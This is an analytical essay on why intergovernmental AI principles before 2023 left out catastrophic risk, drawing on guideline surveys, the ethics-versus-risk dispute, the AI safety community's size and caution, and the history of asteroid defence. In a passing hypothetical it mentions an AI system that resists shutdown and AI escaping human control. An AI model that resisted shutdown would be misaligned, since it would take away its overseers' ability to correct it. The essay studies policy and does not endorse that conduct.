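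Hagendorff was wrong about at least three documents in his sample: the White House report, the EU group's guidelines and the Asilomar AI Principles. The EU guidelines name AGI in both the draft and the final text. The Asilomar principles are a list of 23 that AI researchers, ethicists and industry leaders drew up at a conference in California in January 2017. One of the list's three categories is "Long-Term Issues", according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Asilomar AI Principles*. Hagendorff ignored passing mentions unless a guideline was very short. That might excuse him for the EU footnote, but not for the White House report, in which officials weighed the danger at some length, or for the Asilomar principles, which run to only 646 words.

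Of the four teams, only Corrêa's gives a figure for long-term concerns. The team classified its 200 documents by the kind of impact each mainly addressed. Concerns were short-term in 47%, both short-term and long-term in 52%, and mainly long-term in 1.5% (three documents). Academic institutions appear to have written two of those three and a non-profit the other, so none came from a government.

The 1.5% understates the share of documents that mention catastrophic risk, because it leaves out every document that discusses extinction alongside present harms, as the White House's does. The 52% may overstate it, because the researchers also put documents in the mixed group for mentioning job losses, autonomous weapons or environmental sustainability. A company that promised to respect privacy and cut its carbon emissions could have been included in that group. The true share could be anywhere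 from a few per cent to about half.

According to Corrêa and colleagues, Jessica Fjeld and her colleagues found that all 36 documents they studied dealt with fairness, 97% with privacy and 69% with "human control of technology". In the OECD and UNESCO texts, similar wording mostly meant that people should be able to overrule particular decisions, not that they should guard against losing control of AI.

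| Survey | Documents | What the researchers recorded | What it offers on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Eleven principles | No category for it |
| Hagendorff | 22 | 22 issues | A claim that AGI is absent, wrong for at least three documents |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Eight principles | No principle of its own |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 17 principles and the time scale of the concerns | 1.5% mainly long-term, 52% mixed |

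The surveys are better evidence of what drafters cared about most. They also show that drafters gave little attention to several subjects besides catastrophic risk. Only 14 of the 84 documents Jobin surveyed dealt with sustainability, and only six with solidarity, which mostly meant protecting people who lose their jobs. Only two of the 22 guidelines Hagendorff reviewed covered AI's hidden harms, such as its energy use and the low-paid work of labelling data.

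A data centre's electricity bill is not speculative. If drafters neglected it too, weak evidence cannot fully explain why they neglected loss of control over AI. Neglecting both fits better with the idea that they favoured problems their invited experts already knew how to address.

But the framing explanation also implies that ethics specialists kept catastrophic risk out and that engineers would have been more open to it. Hagendorff thought nearly the opposite. He suggested that guidelines omitted AGI because most of them came from people trained in computer science, not from philosophers or members of "other speculative disciplines", and he wrote that "real" experts generally found the idea of strong AI rather absurd. Surveys of AI researchers don't support his claim about experts, since the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. He also offered no evidence about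 who wrote the relevant passages. Still, computer scientists who measure bias may have been as narrow in their focus as any ethicist, in which case it mattered more which individuals were invited than which discipline they came from.

### The case for the ethics frame

Officials had good reasons to start with bias and privacy, since the harms in the news had identifiable victims. In 2016 journalists reported that COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending, was almost twice as likely to label Black defendants high-risk as white defendants, among those who did not go on to reoffend. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a person, and the public learned that Cambridge Analytica had used people's data without their consent to target political advertising. Corrêa and colleagues think events like these may explain the surge of interest in AI ethics.

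Legislators could also act on such cases. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) mentions a law on the use of AI in job interviews, a California law requiring bots to identify themselves, and the campaign against a discriminatory algorithm that the British government used on visa applications. A legislator can write the rule about bots in one sentence, and an inspector can quickly check compliance. Before 2023, nobody could write such a simple rule for a superintelligent system or check compliance so easily.

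These remedies existed mostly outside the guidelines, however. Hagendorff concluded that ethics guidelines most often do not change what developers decide. Corrêa's team found that 98% of the documents they reviewed contained non-binding guidance and only 4.5% proposed stricter rules. Bias therefore had much better remedies than loss of control, but the principles themselves were weak on both, so a need for every sentence to be enforceable can hardly explain why drafters left out AGI.

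Another argument for the frame is that present harms may contribute to a later catastrophe. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) suggest in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, that violations of human rights erode democracy, weaker democracies fail to coordinate, and governments that can't coordinate can't deal with existential threats. They admit that this argument needs more empirical research. If they are right, an official who protected voters from manipulation in 2019 was also addressing catastrophic risk, even though the official didn't describe the work that way.

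### The dispute between the two camps

People who work on AI's present harms have suspected since before ChatGPT that talk of extinction does damage. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace this worry to a 2016 *Nature* article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. Interviewees in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) also thought that stories about superintelligence might distract people from more pressing issues. One said that such stories are easy to tell, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

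The dispute became much more prominent in 2023, when *Nature*'s editors called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Heads of government were already discussing catastrophic AI risk by then, so the editorial can't explain why they had ignored it earlier.

Loi and colleagues give the fullest version of the complaint. They take long-term risks seriously, but object to multiplying the probability of extinction by all the people who might ever live. Even with a 1% chance, the result will outweigh any harm to people alive today, including violations of their rights. They also think the probabilities are only opinions that look like measurements. And they suspect that companies find extinction a convenient subject because work on a distant risk, such as superintelligence in 2050, costs them nothing now and lets them keep selling products that discriminate.

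This is a strong objection to anyone who counts trillions of future people, but the case for attention in 2016 did not depend on counting them. In the earlier example of road repairs and AI research, the research could be the better choice even if the government counted only people already alive. The suspicion about companies also fits the EU group poorly. If industry had found long-term risk a useful distraction, the group's many industry members would have had good reason to defend the long-term section, but nobody reports that they did.

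Stix and Maas trace the split to more ordinary differences. Researchers differ on how probable a risk must be before they act on it. They also disagree about whether a simple program that finds an unwanted shortcut to its goal shows how an advanced system might go wrong or just has a bug. Some doubt that anyone can write useful policy now for future systems that may work quite differently from today's, although Stix and Maas did not think many people held this view deeply.

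### Attempts to bridge the gap

Several researchers tried to end the dispute during the principles era, the years from about 2016 to 2021 when governments and organisations issued non-binding principles for AI. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called for people to connect near-term and long-term concerns. In 2020, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the two labels conflated four separate questions: how capable the AI systems are, when their effects will occur, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A researcher studying an extreme harm that could happen soon, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, might fit neither camp.

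Stix and Maas proposed a more practical approach, borrowed from constitutional law: the "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. It suits urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement won't end soon. Their best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

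A government might require AI companies to report whenever a system does something its developers did not intend. A campaigner against discrimination could support the rule because it would expose biased decisions, and someone worried about loss of control could support it as an early warning. Stix and Maas themselves suggested cooperation on military AI, disinformation, manipulation of citizens and the publication of risky research.

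Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the Asilomar conference, that he was happy to endorse one of the conference's principles, which most of his colleagues read as being about long-term risk. "How could I disagree?" he asked. But he was uneasy about what he saw as its premise, that AI had a significant probability of posing an existential risk. A diplomat would have had to do no more than Weld did, which was to accept the sentence without accepting the reason for it.

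Stix and Maas feared that if the two camps kept fighting in public, policymakers would treat them as rival interest groups. They pointed to nanotechnology, where a bitter public dispute in 2003 reduced the field to a caricature. By contrast, scientists who opposed missile defence in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. These cases are suggestive, but the missile scientists were also helped by the American and Soviet governments' fear of each other's weapons.

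They acknowledged that the two sides might fall out as soon as circumstances changed. Worse, the two sides might agree only on something vague, such as "responsible AI", which would hide their differences without telling anyone what to do. Many of the principles that governments had already adopted fit that description.

Intergovernmental texts from before 2023 show little sign of the bridging proposals. This is partly because the G7, the OECD and the G20 had finished their main texts by June 2019, and only UNESCO was still negotiating when Stix and Maas published. Stix and Maas noted that people from both camps had been working together for years on military AI, arguably the most promising area for the proposals. In 2025 Loi and colleagues still described the two perspectives as "structurally at odds", and thought dialogue was impossible as long as one side's method always gave priority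 to preventing extinction.

### Whether one concern crowds out the other

Both camps tend to treat attention as a fixed quantity. Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this belief in three experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third were American, and the second had equal numbers of Americans and Britons. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter, with some differences in the questions between experiments.

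Headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, concern about AI's ability to cause immediate harms rose slightly. In the second, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce the drop. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

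This is good evidence against the claim that a few frightening headlines make the public forget about bias. It is weaker evidence about the principles era, when catastrophic risk was the missing topic, because Hoes and Gilardi focused on whether attention to extinction reduces concern about bias, not the reverse. They also ran the experiments more than a year after ChatGPT's release, when many participants had probably already heard about both risks.

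Rating risks on a scale also differs from drafting a text because a participant can give every risk ten out of ten and take no extra time. A committee with one afternoon left has to decide what to discuss first, and it can run out of time before discussing extinction even if its members are as worried about it as ever.

Policy documents probably had enough space to cover both ethics and catastrophic risk. The White House officials did so in one report in 2016, as did the EU group in its draft. In nine pages, Metzinger's *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter* covers unemployment, political manipulation and self-improving systems that no longer follow human values. The even shorter Bletchley Declaration names catastrophic harm and also calls on governments to address bias, fairness and privacy.

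The EU group had little time, with less than two weeks between the end of its public consultation and the meeting at which it hoped to agree on its first two chapters. Its members could settle a paragraph on privacy by looking up European law, but for one on self-improving AGI they would have had to resolve a dispute that had divided AI researchers for years.

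## The size, access and caution of the AI risk community

The AI risk community was tiny, but it had people in and around the European Union's expert group, which weakens the explanation that catastrophic AI risk stayed off agendas because the community was marginal. Its members met more diplomats and officials than its size would suggest, but they seldom used those meetings to ask for a text on catastrophic AI risk.

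### How small the community was

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar 2017) put spending on AI safety at about $6.6 million in 2016. The figure covers work on risks from advanced AI, not on biased software or self-driving cars. Most of the money paid for technical research, and the largest share went to MIRI.

| Year | Estimated spending | Estimated full-time technical researchers |
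|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Under $2 million | No estimate |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | No estimate |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | No estimate |
| 2017 | $9 million | About 30 |
| 2019 | $40 million | No estimate |
| 2020 | $10 million to $50 million | About 50 |
| 2021 | No comparable estimate | Fewer than 100 |
| 2022 | No comparable estimate | 100 to 300 |

Most of these estimates come from people in or near the community. The estimates use different definitions, so only the general trend is reliable. Part of the 2022 jump in staff probably reflects more thorough counting.

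Far fewer people worked on policy. In 2022 perhaps 50 to 100 people did non-technical work of any kind, including forecasting and strategy. CSER in Cambridge had about three full-time researchers on AI, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had four or five people on policy. These counts leave out sympathisers in government.

Lack of money is a poor explanation from 2021 onwards. That year FLI received a donation of cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, many times what the whole field had spent in any earlier year. In 2022 a fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX promised roughly $32 million for AI safety in about six months, before FTX went bankrupt. But by then the G7, the OECD and the G20 had long since adopted their main texts.

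Even an established field may need decades to get governments to act, as climate advocacy shows. Experts recognised climate change as a serious risk in the 1950s, but governments did not set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change until 1988, according to the Global Priorities Project's report *Existential Risk* (2017). Even a narrow request can take years. The protocol that bans blinding laser weapons came into force in 1998, 12 years after a state first raised the subject. By these standards, a field with about 30 technical researchers in 2017 had little reason to expect a treaty by 2022, though a sentence in a G20 statement would have been a much smaller request.

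### What gives experts influence over diplomats

Suppose fish start dying in a sea that six countries share. The environment ministers don't know whether farms or ships are to blame, so each asks a marine biologist. If the biologists trained in the same science, have corresponded for years and agree that fertiliser is the cause, all six governments get the same advice. The ministers are more likely to take it if other biologists respect the advisers, and more likely still if some of the advisers work in the ministries and will write the first draft of a treaty.

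Political scientists call such a network an epistemic community. Its influence depends largely on whether its members agree on the diagnosis, are respected in the relevant discipline and hold posts in government.

Members of the AI risk community broadly agreed that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and that too few people were working to prevent one. They agreed much less on how likely a catastrophe was. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky was helping to lead Open Philanthropy, a foundation that became the field's largest funder. He reported that year in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that he had found "very large differences of opinion" on the risk of a catastrophic accident. His own rough impression was that such an accident was not very likely, because people would take measures to prevent it.

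The community's low standing among AI researchers was a bigger weakness. Karnofsky noted that the organisations working on the risk had little overlap with mainstream AI research. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger said that most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". An official who asked a computer science department about the risk might well have heard a similar opinion.

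Karnofsky's team asked 35 AI researchers outside its usual circle for a conversation, making a particular effort to include sceptics of catastrophic AI risk, and 25 agreed. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, although a few prominent researchers who may have been sceptical declined to talk. Most of those who did talk had not thought much about the risk. AI researchers were therefore perhaps less hostile to the concern than they seemed, but those without a firm view were unlikely to press a ministry to act on it.

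The number of community members in government posts is harder to assess because nobody in the community published a count. The best-documented contacts with government were workshops, meetings and advisory roles. These let members present their views to officials, but an official drafting a text can add a sentence without having to persuade someone else to include it.

### Access in Helsinki and New York

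The closest relationship with a foreign ministry was with Finland's, which paid researchers at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and their partners to bring existential risk, in FHI's words, "to the international community through diplomatic networks". The researchers held a full-day workshop in Helsinki with several government agencies, then had meetings at the Office of the President and with policy planning and arms control officials. Members of the team also taught a session for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy in an eight-week course on new security issues.

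The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit whose co-founder Max Tegmark had warned delegates about superintelligence in 2015, went on to help write a recommendation for the UN. In 2020 the Secretary-General published a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which had a part on AI. FLI's *Global AI governance at the UN* explains that the UN invited FLI to "co-champion" this part with the governments of Finland and France, UNESCO, the UN data initiative Global Pulse and the office of a senior UN adviser. Together they recommended an advisory body on global AI cooperation.

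The body they recommended had three aims: to help more countries develop and use AI, to bring under-represented groups into global discussions, and to use AI for the UN's development goals. None concerned catastrophic risk. The UN's summary of the roadmap did call for AI that is "safe", alongside "human rights-based" and "sustainable", but this came no closer to addressing catastrophic risk than the OECD's principles did. Nothing in FLI's published accounts suggests that it asked for more, though it may have done so without success, since it was one of several partners and the others had different priorities.

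FLI's accounts also leave some doubt about when it joined. *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (Bello, 2026) dates its appointment to 2021, after the roadmap had proposed the advisory body in 2020. In its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), FLI told the UN that it had taken part in the roadmap as "the civil society champion for AI". If FLI was appointed in 2021, it had less influence on the roadmap than the title of "champion" implies.

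The role produced little before 2023. The UN did not form its High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence until October 2023, according to the body's report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024).

### What the Oxford researchers recommended

The project with Finland's foreign ministry was the community's best opportunity to advise diplomats on what to do about AI. The Global Priorities Project's researchers collected 107 proposals for reducing existential risk, partly at workshops in Oxford. They scored each proposal for difficulty, value and the resources already devoted to it, then cut the list to 17, then six, then three.

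*Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* included AI among the leading existential risks and warned that superintelligence could threaten humanity's survival if it arrived before researchers had solved several hard technical problems. But its three recommendations were to develop rules for research on cooling the planet artificially, rehearse the response to an engineered pandemic, and build international attention to existential risk in general. None of the 17 shortlisted proposals was specific to AI, although one was to study how technologies such as blockchain and lie detection might change diplomacy.

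The researchers did not explain the omission. They had removed ideas that mattered mainly to one research community. These may have included proposals on controlling AI, since most work on that problem was technical. They also wrote that few existing governance instruments could be applied to superintelligence. However, they thought the same of engineered pandemics and artificial cooling, and still made recommendations on both.

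FHI reported that participants in the project's workshops often gave lower ratings to objectives that addressed existential risks directly, such as persuading a large country to stockpile six months of food and fertiliser. FHI thought this might reflect the participants' expertise or the early state of the strategies. If the community's own experts rated no direct measure highly, they would have had little to offer a diplomat who asked for one.

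The recommendation on building attention came closest to what the official texts lacked. The Global Priorities Project suggested a UN General Assembly resolution that would mention the possibility of human extinction, identify some areas of concern and express a wish to reduce the danger. Its researchers admitted the resolution would probably have no noticeable direct effect, but thought diplomats could cite it in later negotiations and would learn about the risks while drafting it. They also considered reports, training courses and a UN office for existential risk.

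So the community did make a request that a diplomat could have acted on, at least for existential risk as a whole, but it lacked people to pursue it. The researchers wrote that it would be very valuable for experts in the international community to set up an advocacy group, and that a skilled team could probably find private money for it. By their account, the shortage of people to do the lobbying was a bigger obstacle in 2017 than funding.

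### What CSER told the EU's expert group

CSER had an even more direct opportunity in the winter of 2018–2019, when the EU's experts asked for comments on the long-term section of their draft. One might have expected a research centre with "existential risk" in its name to defend that section.

CSER did not mention it. Its researchers Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield responded to a different request in the draft and suggested 15 further methods of making AI trustworthy. They took most of these from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report they had helped to write on how criminals, terrorists and rogue states might misuse AI over the next five years. Because the report covered such a short period, it hardly discussed superintelligence.

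They praised the draft's requirements on robustness and safety, and compared an AI system to a bridge, which nobody would call trustworthy if it were unreliable or unsafe. They suggested that developers hire teams to attack their own systems, assess the risks of some research before publishing it, and protect whistleblowers. They also thought governments might in some circumstances monitor the hardware, talent, code and data that go into AI, much as inspectors monitor fissile material.

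Avin and Belfield's final suggestion was to use "nuanced narratives" about AI. They wrote that both "the dystopian 'robot apocalypse' trope" and the utopian story in which automation benefits everyone had obvious shortcomings. They preferred to call AI "dual-use", meaning that people can use it for good or harm.

It would be unfair to read this as a rejection of long-term risk, since someone can dislike the killer-robot trope in films and still think AI might escape human control. Several of the proposals would also help against loss of control. For example, a whistleblower could report a system that resists shutdown as easily as one that leaks data. Stix and Maas later recommended this sort of approach.

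Still, the submission gave officials no reason to keep the disputed section, and they might have taken the remark about robots as a reason to drop it. Belfield had also co-written the Oxford report that suggested a UN resolution on human extinction, so ignorance can't explain the silence. Perhaps he and Avin thought the section would survive without their help, or that practical proposals would do more good. Jaan Tallinn, CSER's co-founder, may also have defended the section inside the group.

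### Why members held back

Members of the risk community had at least three possible reasons for restraint, and each would have discouraged a different kind of request.

| Reason | What a cautious advocate would avoid | Evidence from before 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a race | Telling governments how powerful AI might become | Weak |
| Fear of bad regulation | Asking for binding rules | Strong, from the field's main funder |
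| Concern for credibility | Talking about extinction or superintelligence where it might sound foolish | Strong, from several organisations |

Karnofsky wrote that government regulation of AI at that time "would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive". He thought it might slow down systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He wrote this even though he saw at least a 10% chance that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution would arrive within 20 years, and his foundation was about to make its risks a major priority.

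This made Karnofsky wary of paying people to work on policy. He worried that anyone he funded to think about the misuse of AI would have an incentive to draw attention to it, which would make premature regulation more likely. He was interested in supporting institutions that could advise on whether and when to regulate, even if they argued against it for the foreseeable future. His caution probably helps explain why the field had many more technical researchers than lobbyists.

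He also worried about credibility. He thought publicity had already led to exaggerated press coverage, and that more publicity might turn researchers who opposed regulation against any discussion of the risk. Researchers at the Global Priorities Project similarly warned against alienating the scientists and technologists whose help would be essential, and pointed out that efforts to raise awareness are very hard to "take back". CSER's remark about the robot apocalypse suggests a similar concern.

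Fear of starting a race may have kept some advocates quiet, but there is little evidence that it did. A defence minister who learns that a superintelligent system could decide a war may conclude that his country must build it first, and an advocate who foresees this might prefer to say nothing. Karnofsky mentioned racing only once, as something that might lead institutions to neglect precautions, not as a reason for silence. Anyone who did hold back for this reason had good cause not to write it down, so the lack of evidence proves little. But CSER's researchers had consulted several European governments about how hostile states might misuse AI, which suggests they were not trying to keep governments from noticing AI's military value.

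Fear of bad regulation explains why the community did not ask for a treaty. Concern for credibility better explains why members did not ask for a sentence in a non-binding text such as a G20 statement. A sentence about superintelligence there would regulate nobody, but it could embarrass the person who proposed it. Concern for credibility also fits the way the Oxford researchers presented AI to diplomats, as one item on a list with nuclear war and pandemics, which officials already took seriously. An advocate might reply that fear of regulation extends to non-binding texts because principles often turn into law, and the EU did propose a law on AI two years after its ethics guidelines.

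Some of the advocates' apparent restraint may have come from having no proposal they believed in, and the ratings at the Oxford workshops suggest that this was part of the problem.

### The critics' picture of a rich and closed network

The community's critics describe it as much more powerful. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that several overlapping groups have merged into one well-funded epistemic community, with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They studied how web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold the community together. Its members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which in the critics' view guarantees them a continuing say in the global debate about AI.

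Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf make a broader complaint in their introduction to a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, quoted in Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024). They argue that the power, wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" seem to limit what mainstream computer science publications can discuss. A group can have that kind of influence over an academic discipline without having any over diplomats.

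Transformer, an AI publication funded mainly by Karnofsky's old foundation (now Coefficient Giving), largely agrees that the field is closed. Many of the field's researchers rely on the same few donors, live in the same few cities, and share offices, friends and partners. Krueger found that researchers outside universities gave three main reasons for not publishing in the usual venues, including that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

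These criticisms are compatible with the community's weakness before 2023. Ahmed and colleagues themselves write that its ideas entered the mainstream only recently, helped by FTX's money in 2022, and took on global significance in less than a year. A closed network can be rich and still have little influence on outsiders. If its members publish on their own forums, a diplomat's scientific adviser may never come across their work, and other scientists have less chance to correct or vouch for it.

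The critics' account is therefore more accurate for the years after 2021 than for the principles era. When the OECD's experts met in 2018 and 2019, the field was spending at most tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly on technical research, and many of the people it was training had not yet started their careers. Some later reached influential positions, including Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

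## Fear of ridicule: asteroids, autonomous weapons and AI

Members of the AI risk community often left extinction and superintelligence out of their advice to officials because they feared sounding foolish. Some officials who took the warnings seriously may also have kept quiet to protect their reputations.

Astronomers who wanted governments to search for dangerous asteroids called the ridicule they faced the "giggle factor". *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*, published in the Los Angeles Times in November 2000, describes it as a tendency to snicker at asteroid warnings and treat them as Chicken Little stories. The astronomers still got their search, and campaigners got autonomous weapons onto the agenda in Geneva, even though that subject sounded more like a film plot than asteroids did. These two cases give some idea of how much ridicule can hold back a warning.

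### How ridicule silences a diplomat

Suppose twenty diplomats are preparing a G20 statement in 2018, and six of them privately worry that AI might escape human control. Each of the six would support a sentence about it, but none wants to be the first to propose one. Whoever does risks a joke about the Terminator, and a diplomat who seems unserious will have a harder time in the following week's talks on debt or tariffs. The speaker alone would bear the embarrassment, while the whole world would share any benefit from the sentence. So nobody mentions it. Each of the six sees nineteen colleagues say nothing and concludes that nobody else is worried, which makes it even harder to speak up at the next meeting.

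Silence caused by fear of ridicule can end very quickly. Once a minister nobody dares to laugh at raises the subject, diplomats who had kept their worries to themselves can all speak up at once. Attention would then jump suddenly, as it would if new AI capabilities had surprised governments, so we can't tell from the jump in 2023 which explanation is right.

People also laugh at ideas they find absurd. If an official laughed at Bostrom's argument because the evidence seemed weak, scepticism already explains that official's silence. Ridicule adds to the explanation only if it silenced people who were not sceptics.

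### How asteroids got onto the agenda

Scientists had good reason to worry about asteroids by 1980, when Luis Alvarez and his colleagues linked the extinction of the dinosaurs to an impact. Politicians and the public were slow to take the risk seriously. Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's near-Earth object programme, recalled that in the early 1990s "people would laugh and say, 'Yeah, when was the last time?'" (interview excerpted in The Dish, *From Amnesia To Armageddon*, 2013).

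Congress nonetheless asked NASA to study the danger. The astronomer David Morrison chaired the study, which NASA finished in 1992. His team proposed a telescope survey called Spaceguard to find asteroids more than one or two kilometres across, which are big enough to cause a global disaster. A House committee held the first public hearing on the subject in March 1993.

In a 1994 book chapter excerpted in Cosmic Tusk's *Adults in Charge?*, Lori Garver, later NASA's deputy administrator, and her co-authors named the "giggle factor" as an obstacle to getting money from governments. Some members of Congress doubted that the threat was real, and even those who accepted it felt no urgency, since nobody was writing to them to complain that an asteroid had killed a relative.

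In July 1994, millions of people followed images of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashing into Jupiter in 21 pieces up to two kilometres across. Later that year the House passed a bill telling NASA to catalogue the large comets and asteroids that cross Earth's orbit, but it never became law, according to The Space Review's *US space policy and planetary defense*. *The Policy Trajectory of United States Asteroid Deflection Planning* (Packer, Kurr and Abelkop, 2013) recounts that NASA did not formally accept a similar goal until 1998 and blamed the delay on a lack of money.

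| Year | Step | Target or money |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | House bill, never enacted | Every comet and asteroid over 1 km that crosses Earth's orbit, within 10 years |
| 1998 | NASA adopts a survey goal | 90% of near-Earth objects over 1 km, within 10 years, on about $2 million to $3 million a year |
| 2005 | Act of Congress | 90% of those over 140 m, within 15 years |
| 2012 and 2013 | NASA's budget requests for the search | About $20 million a year |
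| 2014 | First request after the Chelyabinsk explosion | $40.5 million |
| 2025 | NEO Surveyor, a space telescope in preparation | $1.2 billion in total |

By 2004 astronomers had found nearly 60% of an estimated 1,100 asteroids over a kilometre wide, according to *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* (Morrison, 2005). They could rule out an impact within the next century by any asteroid large enough to cause a mass extinction, though not by a comet.

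In February 2013 an asteroid 15 to 20 metres across exploded above Chelyabinsk in Russia, damaging buildings and injuring more than 1,000 people. Later that year the UN General Assembly approved an International Asteroid Warning Network so that astronomers could share their findings. In a second group, national space agencies plan how to deflect an asteroid. In 2025 officials used the formal procedure for alerting both groups for the first time, after the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 rose above 1%. The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025) reports that the estimate reached 3.1% in February, then fell to practically zero within days as astronomers refined the orbit.

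Intergovernmental bodies had taken up asteroids well before Chelyabinsk. Morrison complained in 2005 that the UN, the OECD and the Council of Europe had all discussed the danger without taking any concrete action. Before 2023, such bodies mostly did not discuss catastrophic AI risk at all.

The OECD helped to pay for a meeting on asteroids in Frascati, Italy, in January 2003, and commissioned a paper from the astronomer Clark Chapman. In that paper, *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society*, Chapman (2003) warned that a three-kilometre asteroid might kill a billion people or more and send civilisation into "a new Dark Age". Stefan Michalowski, an OECD official, told Lyman (2003), in *'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists*, that the giggle factor was the biggest barrier they faced. He said this while promoting a meeting that the OECD had co-sponsored, so the barrier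 can't have been very high there.

Ridicule may have had more influence on texts that political leaders sign. No top-level US space policy mentioned the danger from asteroids until 2010, 18 years after Morrison's study. President Bill Clinton's administration left the danger out of its policy in the 1990s, when public interest was high, but included a robotic presence on Mars. The G7's 2018 statement on AI is more like that space policy than like the Frascati meeting. Leaders may leave out a subject that their own experts are openly working on, although fear of ridicule is only one possible reason.

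### Why asteroids did better than aliens

Congress could be much harsher. In October 1992 NASA began a planned ten-year search for radio signals from alien civilisations. Congressional staff cited in *NASA Search for Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future* said the search suffered from the "giggle factor", because a legislator could easily get into the newspapers by linking it to little green men. John Duncan, a Republican from Tennessee, did this when he persuaded the House to remove the programme's funding from a bill. Congress ended the search within a year, cutting its annual budget of $12.3 million, according to Reason's *E.T., Phone Earth*. Private donors gave $4.4 million in the next three months, so the search still had serious supporters.

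Congress may also have wanted to save money, and an alien search was an easy target. But the same agency ran an asteroid search in the same years, and those astronomers kept their support. They had several advantages that people who warned about AI mostly lacked.

The most important was probably an impact frequency that anyone could check. A congressman who doubted it could ask another astronomer to count the craters on the Moon. Chapman (1998), in *Case Study*, put the chance of an impact by an object over a kilometre wide at 1 in 1,000 per century. Impacts that would cause a global disaster are rarer, and Morrison expected one or two in a million years. If there are two and each kills a quarter of humanity, a person's chance of dying that way in a given year is 1 in 2 million. Morrison's own figure was about 1 in a million, or perhaps two or three times lower, which he compared to the risk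 of a return flight on an airliner.

Two such impacts in a million years means a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. The typical AI researcher in Grace's surveys gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, which is 250 times as high. The size of the risk therefore doesn't explain why AI was easier to ridicule than asteroids. But an official who quoted Grace's figure would have had no physical evidence comparable to the craters.

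For asteroids, the visible event was a comet's collision with Jupiter. According to The Space Review's analysis, policy would have advanced far more slowly without it, if at all. That may overstate its effect, since the NASA study and the first hearing came before the collision, and NASA took four more years to adopt a goal. People had asked Yeomans when an impact last happened, and the answer was now "last summer." The collision also hurt nobody, and Garver and her co-authors had looked forward to it as a chance to educate the public without terrifying anyone. AlphaGo's victory in 2016 was just as visible, but viewers saw a machine play a board game very well, not escape anyone's control.

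Astronomers could also offer Congress a cheap first step, which was to search for kilometre-sized asteroids with telescopes about a metre wide. Amateurs did much of the follow-up work for free. The search could also end the worry, because astronomers can work out whether an asteroid will hit Earth once they know its orbit. AI had cheap first steps too, such as the monitoring that White House officials recommended in 2016, but monitoring would not have let an official announce that 60% of the danger was gone.

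Finally, asteroids had a respected sponsor with power over a budget in George Brown of California, who chaired the House science committee. He stayed interested for years, and Congress named the 2005 act after him. A committee chairman can hold a hearing even if his colleagues ridicule the subject. Hawking was far more famous than Brown, but he could only write articles. Georgia's UN mission, which sponsored the 2015 briefing on AI, had other priorities.

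The experts' tone may also have helped. At the May 1998 hearing where NASA adopted its goal, Chapman (1998) told members in *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids* that they should think about the threat but could "still sleep well at night". Bostrom could not honestly have given the same reassurance about AI.

The philosopher Joel Marks (2022) argues in *The Worst Case* that governments now concentrate on asteroids that could destroy a city, because these are the most likely to hit, and neglect objects like the one that killed the dinosaurs. But NASA searched for civilisation-threatening asteroids first and turned to smaller ones after finding most of the large ones, which is evidence against the idea that officials only ever accepted the less far-fetched part of the warning.

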